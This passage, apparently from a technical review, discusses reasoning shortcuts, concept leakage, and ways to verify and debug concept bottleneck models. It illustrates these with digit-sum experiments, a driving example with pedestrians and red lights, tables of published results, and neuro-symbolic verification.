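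That explanation is plausible, but the annotations did not rule out the shortcut. They were assigned by species, so the background still determined all 112 concepts in the training data. Concept supervision made the shortcut harder to learn than using the wings, which seems to explain part of the improvement. The models still misidentified nearly half the birds, and the share of wrong concepts rose from about 3% to 7%, or roughly eight per photograph. Annotating each image separately could help more, provided that the concept varies within each background.

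The researchers call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Later work tested a different kind of shift, in which the individual concepts look the same but occur in new combinations. Concept supervision helped much less with this shift, as the experiments with learned decision layers below show.

### Sixteen pairs of digits

The most informative test of partial annotation is the 2023 experiment by Marconato and colleagues in which models learn to add two handwritten digits from 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Eight pairs contain only even digits and eight only odd ones. They come from eight sums:

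- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

All the models process each digit separately with the same network, the restriction that removed every shortcut when the training set was complete.

It doesn't remove them here. Suppose the network reads a 4 as some number t. The sums then force it to read 6 as 10 − t, 8 as 12 − t, 0 as t − 4 and 2 as t − 2. All five readings are digits from 0 to 9 if t is between 4 and 9, which gives six solutions, only one of them right. The odd digits work the same way, so 6 × 6 = 36 maps fit the labels. (The paper counts seven on each side and 49 in total, but the seventh doesn't satisfy the equations.)

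The researchers annotated only 4s and 9s, which in theory is enough to determine the other digits. They don't report how many images they annotated. The training set has 6,720 pairs, so if they annotated every 4 and 9, and the eight sums were equally common, about 3,360 of the 13,440 digit images were annotated.

They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor, which use the rule of addition in different ways:

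- **DeepProbLog** computes the label's probability from the concepts by applying the rule, both in training and in use.
- **The semantic loss** is a penalty for concepts that contradict the label under the rule. A small learned layer predicts the label, and the rule plays no part once training is over.
- **Logic tensor networks** turn the rule into a score between 0 and 1 for how well the concepts and label satisfy it. For example, they score "a or b" as a + b − ab.

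The table shows the results of adding concept annotations, an entropy term and a reconstruction term, separately and together. Each cell gives the F1 score for the labels and then for the concepts, out of 100, averaged over ten runs.

| Added to the labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1, 0.1 | 99.3, 0.2 | 98.1, 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8, 0.1 | 99.5, 0.1 | 76.3, 0.0 |
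| Entropy | 98.1, 0.1 | 99.4, 0.1 | 81.9, 53.9 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4, 0.2 | 99.6, 0.1 | 97.9, 38.1 |
| Annotations | 84.9, 0.1 | 99.3, 21.5 | 98.1, 0.2 |
| Annotations and reconstruction | 84.0, 1.9 | 99.3, 61.5 | 98.1, 0.2 |
| Annotations and entropy | 91.9, 88.0 | 99.4, 41.5 | 98.2, 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4, 96.2 | 99.5, 47.2 | 98.1, 98.5 |

Annotations alone did not help DeepProbLog or logic tensor networks. Adding the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.1 to 88.0, and adding reconstruction as well raised it to 96.2. The annotations were still essential, since no model scored above 54 without them. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's later comparison on the same task, described above, the three predictors ranked in much the same order.

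#### Why the annotations failed alone

Without annotations, DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks both used only three digits. Only two of the 36 maps use so few. One of them maps 4 and 9 to 7; 2, 3, 7 and 8 to 5; and 0, 1, 5 and 6 to 3. It gets every sum right while misidentifying every digit, which is consistent with concept scores close to zero.

Gradient descent moves in small steps, which makes such a solution hard to leave. If the network starts to read 4 correctly and changes nothing else, it computes 4 + 6 as 7 and 4 + 8 as 9, so the label loss rises on half of the even pairs. To reach the intended solution without losing accuracy on the way, it would have to change how it reads all five even digits at once. The theory shows that the annotations leave only one best solution, but not that gradient descent will reach it. DeepProbLog didn't reach it, and its label score of 85 shows that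 it hadn't fitted the sums either.

The entropy term penalizes the three-digit solution heavily because it leaves seven digits unused. If the eight sums are equally common, the penalty is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 for the intended reading. Only one other map has a penalty as low as 0.02. It swaps the even digits with the odd ones, so 4 becomes 9 and 9 becomes 4. A single annotated 4 is enough to distinguish this map from the intended one, which the entropy term can't do alone. This is presumably why neither addition helped DeepProbLog by itself but the two together worked so well.

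How the researchers chose the weights is also part of the explanation. They picked the settings with the best label score on validation data, and only then checked how well the added term worked. But logic tensor networks had a label score of 98.1 while getting every digit wrong, so the researchers had no reason, based on label scores, to give the annotations more weight. They found that concept supervision interfered with the training of these networks and settled on a weight of 0.01. The resulting model was almost the same as the one trained without concept supervision.

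The semantic loss failed differently, since it did learn to read the 4s and 9s. In DeepProbLog, reading a 4 correctly constrains how the model reads 6 and 8, because the digits must add up to the label. With the semantic loss, the learned layer can output the right sum whatever digits the model reads, so the constraint is much weaker. Its best concept score was 61.5, with annotations and reconstruction, and adding entropy lowered it to 47.2. Designers of such a model should expect to annotate nearly every value of every concept.

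#### How large a share to annotate

*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) varies the share of annotated images in a set of 70,000. Concept accuracy rose steadily with this share and was close to perfect for most concepts when every image had annotations. Models learned structural properties easily but needed far more examples to learn surface properties such as color.

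The amount of annotation needed also depended on the rule. With 1% of the images annotated (700 examples), the concepts were good enough for simple rules. A harder rule that combined colors with positions failed at 1% and 25% but worked at 75%, when the models got 89.4% of the colors right. A team that tests its annotations on an easy rule could therefore conclude that it has enough, then find that the concepts aren't good enough for the rule it cares about.

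### When the model also learns the rule

So far the rule of addition was given. A concept bottleneck model usually has to learn its decision layer as well, which makes joint reasoning shortcuts possible. To define these precisely, Bortolotti and colleagues first describe the intended solution as one in which

- each predicted concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, though the order and the names of the values may differ, and
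- the decision layer undoes this renaming and then applies the correct rule.

A model has a *joint reasoning shortcut* if it fits the training labels as well as possible but is not a solution of this kind. Its concepts, its rule, or both may be wrong.

Renaming must be allowed because the labels don't determine which output is called "pedestrian". A model that swaps the names still works properly if its decision layer swaps them back, and a person can correct the names by comparing the outputs with some annotated images.

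In the car example, 27 maps fit the labels when the rule is fixed, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If the model also learns the rule, there are 16 possible rules, because each of the four predicted combinations can mean "stop" or "go". In total, 216 pairs of a map and a rule fit the labels. Eight are the intended solution under different names, which leaves 208 joint shortcuts. The totals depend on how the designers restrict the extractor and the decision layer, but they can grow quickly. For deciding whether two digits from 0 to 4 have an odd sum, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with the rule given and about 100,000 without it.

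#### When both parts can be recovered

The same paper proves that if no joint shortcut exists among the models that always give definite answers, any model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and the intended rule. The proof relies on the same assumptions as the result for a fixed rule, including the one about spreading probability over combinations with different labels.

Designers can again check for shortcuts by counting. The task of adding two digits has no shortcuts when the training set contains all the pairs of digits. In the experiments, a concept bottleneck model trained on such a set without concept annotations reached F1 scores of 0.99 out of 1 for the digits and 1.00 for the rule.

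When the label was only whether the sum was odd, the same kind of model still scored 0.90 on the labels but only 0.09 on the concepts. It had merged most of the digits, as we would expect, since telling a 2 from an 8 doesn't help decide whether a sum is odd. The researchers attribute this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest solution that fits. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule, but it still scored only 0.43 on the digits, compared with 0.99 on the labels.

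#### What concept annotations added

Annotating every concept on every training image forces the extractor to learn the right concepts, at least for the combinations in the data, but it doesn't force the decision layer to use the right ones. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the layer can use either of them, and the labels won't show which. In a city where pedestrians only crossed at red lights, a learned layer could ignore the pedestrians, however well the extractor recognized them.

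Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with their digit-parity example, in which the training set has no even-odd pairs and a model can predict the labels by subtraction. Concept supervision gave the model the true digits for every image, and *knowledge supervision* trained the decision layer directly on true digits and their labels, much as in the independent schedule. The scores are F1, where 1 is the maximum.

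| Supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, even-odd pairs | Rule, even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| With knowledge | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| With both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Complete concept annotations raised the label score on the new pairs from 0.01 to 0.40. This is still a failure, because every new pair has the label "odd" and a model that always answered "odd" would have got them all right. The training set lacks 25 of the 100 pairs. A decision layer that can treat each pair separately can give either label to each missing pair, so even if the model recognizes every digit correctly, 2²⁵ rules (about 34 million) fit the training data.

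With both kinds of supervision, the labels on new pairs were as good as on familiar ones. But when the researchers fed the true digits of those pairs into the decision layer, it scored only 0.69, with wide variation between runs (± 0.27). A checker who looked only at the labels would have missed this problem. A layer that gives the right answer from the predicted digits should also give it from the true ones, so this one may have used some detail of the predicted probabilities that a plain "4" or "7" doesn't have.

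On the ordinary parity task, more concept annotations improved every measure. Entropy and reconstruction terms, which had worked for DeepProbLog on the sums, brought no further gain in the concepts or the rule, separately or together, probably because parity labels contain so little information about the digits. A network can use all ten outputs equally often by sorting the even digits by handwriting style instead of by value, and still predict every label correctly. Contrastive learning did keep the model from merging the digits. The survey by Marconato and colleagues likewise concludes that concept supervision and training on several tasks help with joint shortcuts but don't remove all of them.

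Writing down the missing combinations is easier than finding more images of them. An engineer who knows the traffic rule can write "pedestrian, red light: stop" and train the decision layer on it without a photograph. But if the engineer can do this for every combination, there is little reason for the model to learn the rule. In high-stakes uses, it seems better to hard-code the rule wherever people agree on one, and to keep learned layers for cases such as disease grading, where the exact relationship between the findings and the grade may be uncertain.

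### Signs of trouble

Some of these failures are visible during training if someone looks at more than the label score.

**The model doesn't fit its own annotations.** This happened with DeepProbLog on the 4s and 9s. A higher weight, an entropy term or a period of training on the concepts alone is worth trying before buying more annotations.

**Label accuracy can fall as concept accuracy rises.** In the 2023 driving experiment by Marconato and colleagues, annotations raised the concept score from 39 to 61 but lowered the label score from 71 to 68. The drop may be harmless, because a model that stops using a shortcut loses whatever accuracy the shortcut provided. It may also mean that the annotations contain mistakes, or that the label depends on something missing from the list of concepts. Applying the rule to the annotations helps here, as it does in finding annotation errors. If the resulting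 labels are poor, a better extractor won't fix the problem.

Lowering λ until the label score recovers may let the shortcut back in. It is safer to set a minimum accuracy for the important concepts in advance and compare label scores only among models that meet it.

**Good concept scores apply only to the annotated combinations.** The model trained with the semantic loss made almost no mistakes on 4s and 9s but misread most of the other digits, so a test on only 4s and 9s would have missed the problem. An average over all images can also hide it when the unannotated combinations are rare. Concept scores should therefore be reported separately for each combination, and at least one combination should be annotated only for testing. For the car, the obvious choice is frames with both a pedestrian and a red light. If the extractor recognizes both in these frames without having trained on their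 annotations, it has probably learned to recognize each separately. If it detects only the red light, its high score on the other frames is no reason to trust it with the ambulance.

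## Checking that the learned concepts mean what their names say

Designers name an extractor's output "pedestrian", but it may respond to something else. A checker can start by comparing the outputs with annotations that the model didn't train on, which exposes most reasoning shortcuts. But this check can miss two faults, even in a model with full concept supervision. A concept's probability may pass extra information to the decision layer, or the extractor may predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the image.

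### Comparing outputs with held-out annotations

Suppose the checker has 100 annotated frames: 40 with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, 30 with only a red light, 20 with only a pedestrian and 10 with both. A *confusion matrix* has a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each predicted one. The faulty network from the car example, which reports "red light only" whenever the car should stop, produces this matrix:

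| True combination | Predicted: neither | Predicted: red light only | Predicted: pedestrian only | Predicted: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All 100 labels are right, and the accuracy of each concept looks tolerable, with "red light" right in 80 frames and "pedestrian" in 70. The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It is 0.80 for "red light" but 0 for "pedestrian", which means the model never correctly detects a pedestrian. The average of 0.40 would hide this, so a checker should report every concept separately.

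The benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues adds a score for *concept collapse*, the merging of different concepts into one:

collapse = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of combinations in the matrix and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. The faulty network uses two of the four, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

A network that swaps the two concepts produces a different matrix:

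| True combination | Predicted: neither | Predicted: red light only | Predicted: pedestrian only | Predicted: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The labels are still perfect, and the collapse is 0, the best possible score, because all four columns are in use. But both concepts have an F1 score of only 0.29, and the ambulance would drive on in the 20 frames with only a pedestrian. Bortolotti and colleagues similarly measured a collapse of 0.00 for logic tensor networks trained on the Kandinsky patterns, but a concept F1 score of 0.35.

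The collapse score is also fragile because a single prediction is enough to count a column as used. If the faulty network recognized the pedestrian in one frame of each kind, its collapse would fall from 0.5 to 0 even though it still missed 28 of the 30 pedestrians. The score also depends on m, which should count only the concept combinations that occur in the test set. BDD-OIA's 4,572 test images can show only a tiny fraction of its concept combinations, so if m counted every possible combination, even a perfect extractor would have a collapse above 0.99. Collapse is most useful for diagnosing why a concept score is low.

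A test set needs more images of rare concept combinations than their frequency would suggest. If an extractor makes no mistakes on 10 frames that contain both concepts, its true error rate on such frames could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With 100 frames and no mistakes, the limit is 3%. A checker with no annotations can still look for disagreement between extractors, as the bears method does.

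### Information that leaks through a concept

Leakage can occur even when every concept has a perfect F1 score. Suppose the car's designers list only one concept, "pedestrian", and let the model learn its own decision layer. The car must still stop at red lights, so the labels depend on something that the list leaves out. If the extractor and the decision layer train together, they can solve this by using three levels of probability:

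| In the image | "Pedestrian" output | Read as | Decision | Decision after a person enters the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | No | Go | Go |
| Red light only | 0.40 | No | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | 0.99 | Yes | Stop | Stop |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the concept prediction is correct in every frame. The decision layer has learned a cut-off of 0.2, so the label is also correct. But an investigator who asks why the car stopped at a red light would find only "no pedestrian".

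Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a case like this with three independent yes-or-no concepts. The label was "yes" if at least two of them were true. The researchers gave the model annotations for only two concepts. Its label predictions reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.999, where guessing scores 0.5 and the true values of two concepts allow at most 0.875. The model's two concept outputs must therefore have carried information about the third concept, and each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

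Adding a spare output for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because that output didn't reliably learn the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between concepts. But uncorrelated outputs can still carry information about each other, and the researchers could still predict each concept from the outputs meant for the others.

Leakage doesn't require joint training either. In another experiment, the same researchers took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an extractor on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was "no" for every image. They then froze the extractor and trained a decision layer on its outputs to predict whether each digit was odd. Accuracy should have been 50%, because concept answers that are the same for every image contain no information about which digits are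 odd, but it was 69%.

This happened because the outputs were not exactly zero. They varied slightly from image to image, along the main dimension on which the images differ. That dimension alone is enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time. The decision layer, a network with two hidden layers, was flexible enough to use these small differences. The differences can't have represented resemblance to a 4, because the extractor's training data contained no 4s.

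The knee x-rays show how large the effect can be on real data. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) compared models trained with only one of the ten clinical findings in the bottleneck to models trained with all ten. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in the predicted arthritis grade.

| What the decision layer receives | One finding | All ten findings |
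|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Predictions, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictions, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, removing nine of the ten findings hardly affected the grades. If a single output named "bone spurs" can replace all ten findings, it must contain information about more than bone spurs. With independent training, the prediction of one finding was about as useful as its true value, as it should be.

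#### Measuring the leak

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measure leakage using *mutual information*, written I(a, b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. For concept i, with predicted value Cᵢ and true value Gᵢ, the *concepts-task leakage* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Cᵢ, y) − I(Gᵢ, y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label y. The score is 0 if the prediction reveals no more about the label than the true concept does.

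In the example with three levels of probability, suppose half the frames show neither a pedestrian nor a red light, a quarter show only a red light, and a quarter show a pedestrian. H(y) is then 1 bit. Knowing whether a pedestrian is actually present removes 0.31 bits of this uncertainty, but the predicted probability removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.69.

A second score, *interconcept leakage*, measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do:

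ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)) − I(Gᵢ, Gⱼ)/√(H(Gᵢ)H(Gⱼ))).

Both scores require annotated test data. They also depend on estimates of mutual information, which get less reliable when each concept has many dimensions.

Parisini and colleagues used these scores on artificial datasets to study four causes of leakage. The first is giving the concepts too little weight in training. More weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and at very high weights the models sometimes failed to learn the label. The second is representing concepts in a format that can carry extra information. Concepts represented as raw scores leaked more than those represented as probabilities, and raising the concept weight reduced their leakage less.

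The third cause is an incomplete list of concepts. When the researchers removed about a third of the concepts, leakage increased in eight of nine comparisons. The fourth is a decision layer that is too simple for the rule it has to learn. This increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. For example, a linear layer can represent "a pedestrian or a red light" but not "exactly one of the two", so training pushes the extractor to compute part of the rule. Designers often choose linear layers because they are easy to inspect, but this choice can make the concepts less trustworthy.

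*Concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value, leaked at every setting the researchers tried. Training supervises only a probability calculated from these numbers, while the decision layer uses the numbers themselves.

An obvious fix is to round every concept to "yes" or "no" before it reaches the decision layer. In the example, this turns 0.40 into "no", and the car drives through red lights. This makes the driving worse, but the label errors now reveal that a concept is missing.

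The two papers disagree about whether rounding is enough to prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that a model with independent training and rounded concepts can't leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even meaningless yes-or-no outputs can together capture a lot about the data. Both can be true, because a rounded concept can only carry extra information if it is sometimes wrong. If an extractor wrongly reports a pedestrian at some red lights, for example, its mistakes help to predict "stop". Rounding therefore works best when the concepts are already accurate.

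Newer architectures have not solved the problem. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) compare ten designs against six requirements. They credit four designs with preventing leakage, but none with meeting all six requirements.

### Where in the image a prediction comes from

Even a concept output without leakage may rely on a spurious cue. For example, the output for "pedestrian" may depend on the presence of a crossing. Comparing the output with held-out annotations will not reveal this if pedestrians and crossings are also correlated in the test images.

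Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this fault with *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for a bird model's "wing pattern" concept covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg with all three mapping methods. Independent training did not help, which makes sense because the bird annotations describe species rather than individual photographs.

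The researchers suspect that saliency maps may not suit this kind of model. A more direct test is to cover part of the image. The "pedestrian" output should fall when the checker hides the pedestrian, but hardly change when the checker hides a patch of empty road.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran this test on three datasets in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* The numbers are the average change in a concept's predicted probability.

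| Images | Covering the named part or object | Covering a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

For birds, which part the researchers covered made almost no difference. The model could still predict the color of a hidden tail, apparently from the head and body. An ornithologist might make the same inference and usually be right, but unusual cases matter most in verification, and such a model would predict the usual tail color for a bird with an unusual tail.

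The model for simple shapes passed this test but failed a harsher one. Raman and colleagues searched for the changes outside a shape that would most affect the model's prediction for that shape. These changes moved the prediction by more than 0.9 on average in networks with seven layers. This happened even though the shapes in each training image were independent, which left no spurious correlation to learn, and the model predicted every concept correctly on ordinary images. This weakness matters mainly if someone might tamper with the images. Training on a wider variety of concept combinations helped against more ordinary changes.

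Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, provide the clearest evidence that concept scores can't detect this fault. They trained the same architecture with and without *region masks*, which outline where each concept appears, then checked whether the strongest evidence for a concept lay in or near the correct region. The concept score (mean average precision) and the location score are both percentages.

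| Dataset | Concept score, with masks | Concept score, without | Right place, with masks | Right place, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) | 88.5 | 88.2 | 83.6 | 39.9 |
| Parts of animals and vehicles (Pascal-Part) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 35.6 |
| Birds | 32.0 | 32.8 | 98.4 | 17.8 |

On Pascal-Part, two models with identical concept scores differed by 54 percentage points in how often their evidence came from the right place. The location test is also lenient, because it accepts any region that overlaps a 90-by-90-pixel window, about a sixth of the image, around the strongest evidence. Stricter scoring would lower all of these figures.

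### Correcting a concept and watching the label

An *intervention test* replaces the predicted findings with the true ones, as Koh and colleagues did for the knee x-rays. It mainly tests the decision layer, though people sometimes treat it as a test of the whole model.

In the example of the car with a fixed rule, if someone enters the true value of every concept, a correct rule always gives the correct label, whatever the extractor predicted. The faulty network would therefore get a perfect score.

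Correcting one concept at a time can reveal more. For a frame with only a pedestrian, the faulty network predicts "red light, no pedestrian". If the person corrects "red light" first, the concepts become "no red light, no pedestrian" and the decision changes from "stop" to "go". This correction makes the label wrong, which shows that another concept is also wrong. If the person starts with "pedestrian" instead, the label never changes. Either way, the person needs to know the true concepts, and comparing them with the predictions would have exposed the fault directly.

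The test is more useful when the model has learned its decision layer. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical scores. The last column shows how much less accurate a model's decision layer was, when given the true concepts, than a layer trained on them from the start.

| Data | Model | Concepts right | Labels right | Accuracy lost on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
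| Table of numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Table of numbers | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Artificial 3D scenes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Artificial 3D scenes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

Both models for 3D scenes look perfect on held-out data, yet one loses two thirds of its label accuracy when a person enters the true concepts. The model's rounded predictions already match those concepts, but its decision layer had been using the exact probabilities. Correcting this model's concepts during use would therefore make it less accurate.

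According to Parisini and colleagues, a poor result always means leakage, but leakage can also occur with a good result. The model with only a "pedestrian" concept is an example of the second case. Entering the true values lowers its accuracy from 100% to 75%, since it now drives through red lights. But a decision layer trained on the true values would also reach only 75%, because it has no information about red lights either. The table's measure of lost accuracy is therefore zero, even though the leakage score is 0.69.

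The first part seems slightly too strong. Suppose an extractor swaps "pedestrian" and "red light", and a learned decision layer for the ambulance's rule swaps them back. Entering the true values would then produce wrong labels, although neither output carries extra information. Whether or not the outputs carry extra information, a poor result means the decision layer doesn't use the concepts as their names suggest, which is reason enough to reject the model.

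A good result on an intervention test means even less for concept embedding models. They learn to respond well to corrections because their training includes random ones, but they may still rely on leaked information when nobody intervenes. An intervention test on any model also cannot show which part of the image a concept came from, because the person's answer replaces the extractor's.

### Removing concepts and retraining

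Some models discover their own concepts, which may include ones no expert would want, such as "beach" for identifying a seabird. The simplest repair is to delete those concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows that deletion often isn't enough and proposes a method called CBDebug to complete the repair.

A person first reviews the model's concepts and marks the unwanted ones. CBDebug then records how strongly each training image activates those concepts and gives more weight to images that break the usual pattern. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 90% of each appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on water then make up 45% of the images and waterbirds on land 5%. If background and species were unrelated, each would make up 25%. The ideal weights are 25/45 = 0.56 for a waterbird on water and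 25/5 = 5 for one on land. When all the images are weighted this way, the background no longer predicts the species.

CBDebug estimates the weights by training a classifier to tell the real data from a copy with shuffled labels. If the classifier gives an image probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is η/(1 − η). A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters the images with low weights. It might blend bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water while keeping the label. It then retrains the model.

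Six people tested the method on two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts as image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses 10 to 30 concepts described in words. Waterbirds and MetaShift are image datasets with known spurious correlations. The table shows accuracy on the group where each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
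|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deleting the background concepts helped PIP-Net a little but made Post-hoc CBM much worse. A model that has relied on the background may have learned little about the birds, so it has almost nothing left to use without those concepts, especially if it had few to begin with. The remaining concepts may also leak some of the deleted information.

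Ordinary retraining is also a problem because the data still contain the correlation. After the users deleted concepts such as "beach" and "forest", one retrained model started to rely on "water" and "bamboo". When retrained with CBDebug, the model's main concepts were all features of birds.

The gains vary a lot, however. The 51.9% for Post-hoc CBM has a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting without altered images did slightly better, at 55.6%. The researchers retrained all of PIP-Net but only the decision layer of Post-hoc CBM, so Post-hoc CBM's extractor kept any faults it had.

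Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model choose the unwanted concepts for Post-hoc CBM. On celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.58, which is only a little better than guessing.

This approach doesn't transfer directly to the car, because its designers need the "pedestrian" concept and can't delete it, even if its output also responds to crossings. They could still use the reweighting step if they recorded which images contain a crossing. They would then need new test images, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes one audit may fix only the faults that appear in that audit's images.

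### Tying concepts to visible evidence

Several methods from 2026 build the check into the model, so that a person can see what each concept responds to.

Yan and colleagues use region masks to check what each concept responds to. Their model maps the evidence for a concept across the image and averages the map to get the concept's score, so a checker can see which parts of the image contributed. Training rewards evidence inside the mask and penalizes evidence outside it. Training also blurs the marked region and compares the effect with that of blurring other regions of similar size, because a network can move information from one part of the image to another before it makes the map.

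Masks on every image would be expensive, but a small number can help a lot. With concept annotations and masks on only 5% of the training images, the model's evidence fell in the correct region more often than any of twelve earlier models' evidence did, on all six datasets with marked regions. The margin over the best earlier model ranged from 3 to 29 percentage points.

For a driving dataset the size of BDD-OIA, 5% is 804 images. Outlining three concepts in each would cost about $300, assuming each outline takes 30 seconds and annotators earn $15 an hour. But none of the datasets contains driving scenes, and a distant pedestrian is harder to outline than a bird's wing.

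*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) defines each concept by example pictures. The model cuts an image into parts, matches each part to its most similar stored example, and copies that example's concepts. A person can check the examples and their concepts in a table. If the model had swapped pedestrians and red lights, the table would show a picture of a pedestrian marked "red light", and the person could correct that entry without retraining.

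To test such corrections, the researchers trained models on colored digits with some wrong annotations. Deleting the wrong examples raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Training on correct annotations gave 99.2%. On photographs of faces, which vary more, the model's concept accuracy was 78.5%, against 81.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. More examples make the model more accurate but give the person more to check. The model also needs a reliable way to divide the image into parts. For birds, the researchers used the whole photograph as a single part, so the examples couldn't show whether "wing color" came from the wing.

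Region masks and example pictures both take human effort. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that effort with an image generator. Their method converts each medical image into the generator's internal code and predicts the concepts from it. To find where a concept appears, the method changes the code to strengthen or weaken the concept, generates the new image, and marks the pixels that differ. It repeats this with changes of different sizes and keeps the areas that differ in at least five of the images. If a concept depended on a hospital's mark, a person should be able to see the mark change too.

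The idea is appealing because it needs no masks, but the evidence for it is thin. Fang and colleagues say that their method locates concepts more accurately than the other models they compared, but they support this only with example pictures. They report no location score, even though their skin dataset includes human annotations of where the concepts appear. A precise outline is also of limited use if the model is often wrong about whether the concept is present. The average concept F1 score was 63% on skin lesions and 39% on chest x-rays, about the same as the best of the other models.

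## Using concepts in formal verification

Annotated images can only test a model on cases that someone has collected. Formal verification can prove that a network has a property for every input in a given set, even an infinite one. Testing every input is infeasible even for small images, since there are about 10⁶¹⁶ possible grayscale images of 16 by 16 pixels with 256 levels of brightness.

A typical property is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. For a network f, an image x* and a small number ε, the property is

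if no pixel of x differs from the matching pixel of x* by more than ε, then f(x) = f(x*).

Engineers can write down a property that mentions only pixels and outputs. "Brake at a stop sign" also needs a definition of a stop sign, which would have to cover every size, angle and kind of light, as well as signs with stickers on them or branches in front. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could write such a definition could use it as a detector and wouldn't need machine learning.

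### A second network as the definition

Their solution is to train a *specification network*, g, whose only job is to detect stop signs. If f is the network that drives the car, the property becomes

for every image x, if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "brake".

Xie and colleagues call this neuro-symbolic verification. They write such properties in a language called NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), in which each property consists of a condition on the inputs, the networks to run and a condition on the outputs. For the stop sign, these are:

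1. x₁ = x₂ (both networks receive the same image)
2. y₁ ← f(x₁) and y₂ ← g(x₂)
3. if y₂ = "stop sign", then y₁ = "brake"

A program then translates both networks and the property into one set of constraints. Most of the constraints describe single neurons. The common ReLU neuron, for example, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last constraint is the opposite of the property: g outputs "stop sign" and f doesn't output "brake". If a solver proves that no image satisfies all the constraints, the property holds for every image. Otherwise, the solver returns an image that violates the property, called a *counterexample*. (The paper's main theorem states this the wrong way round, but the surrounding text shows that this is a misprint.)

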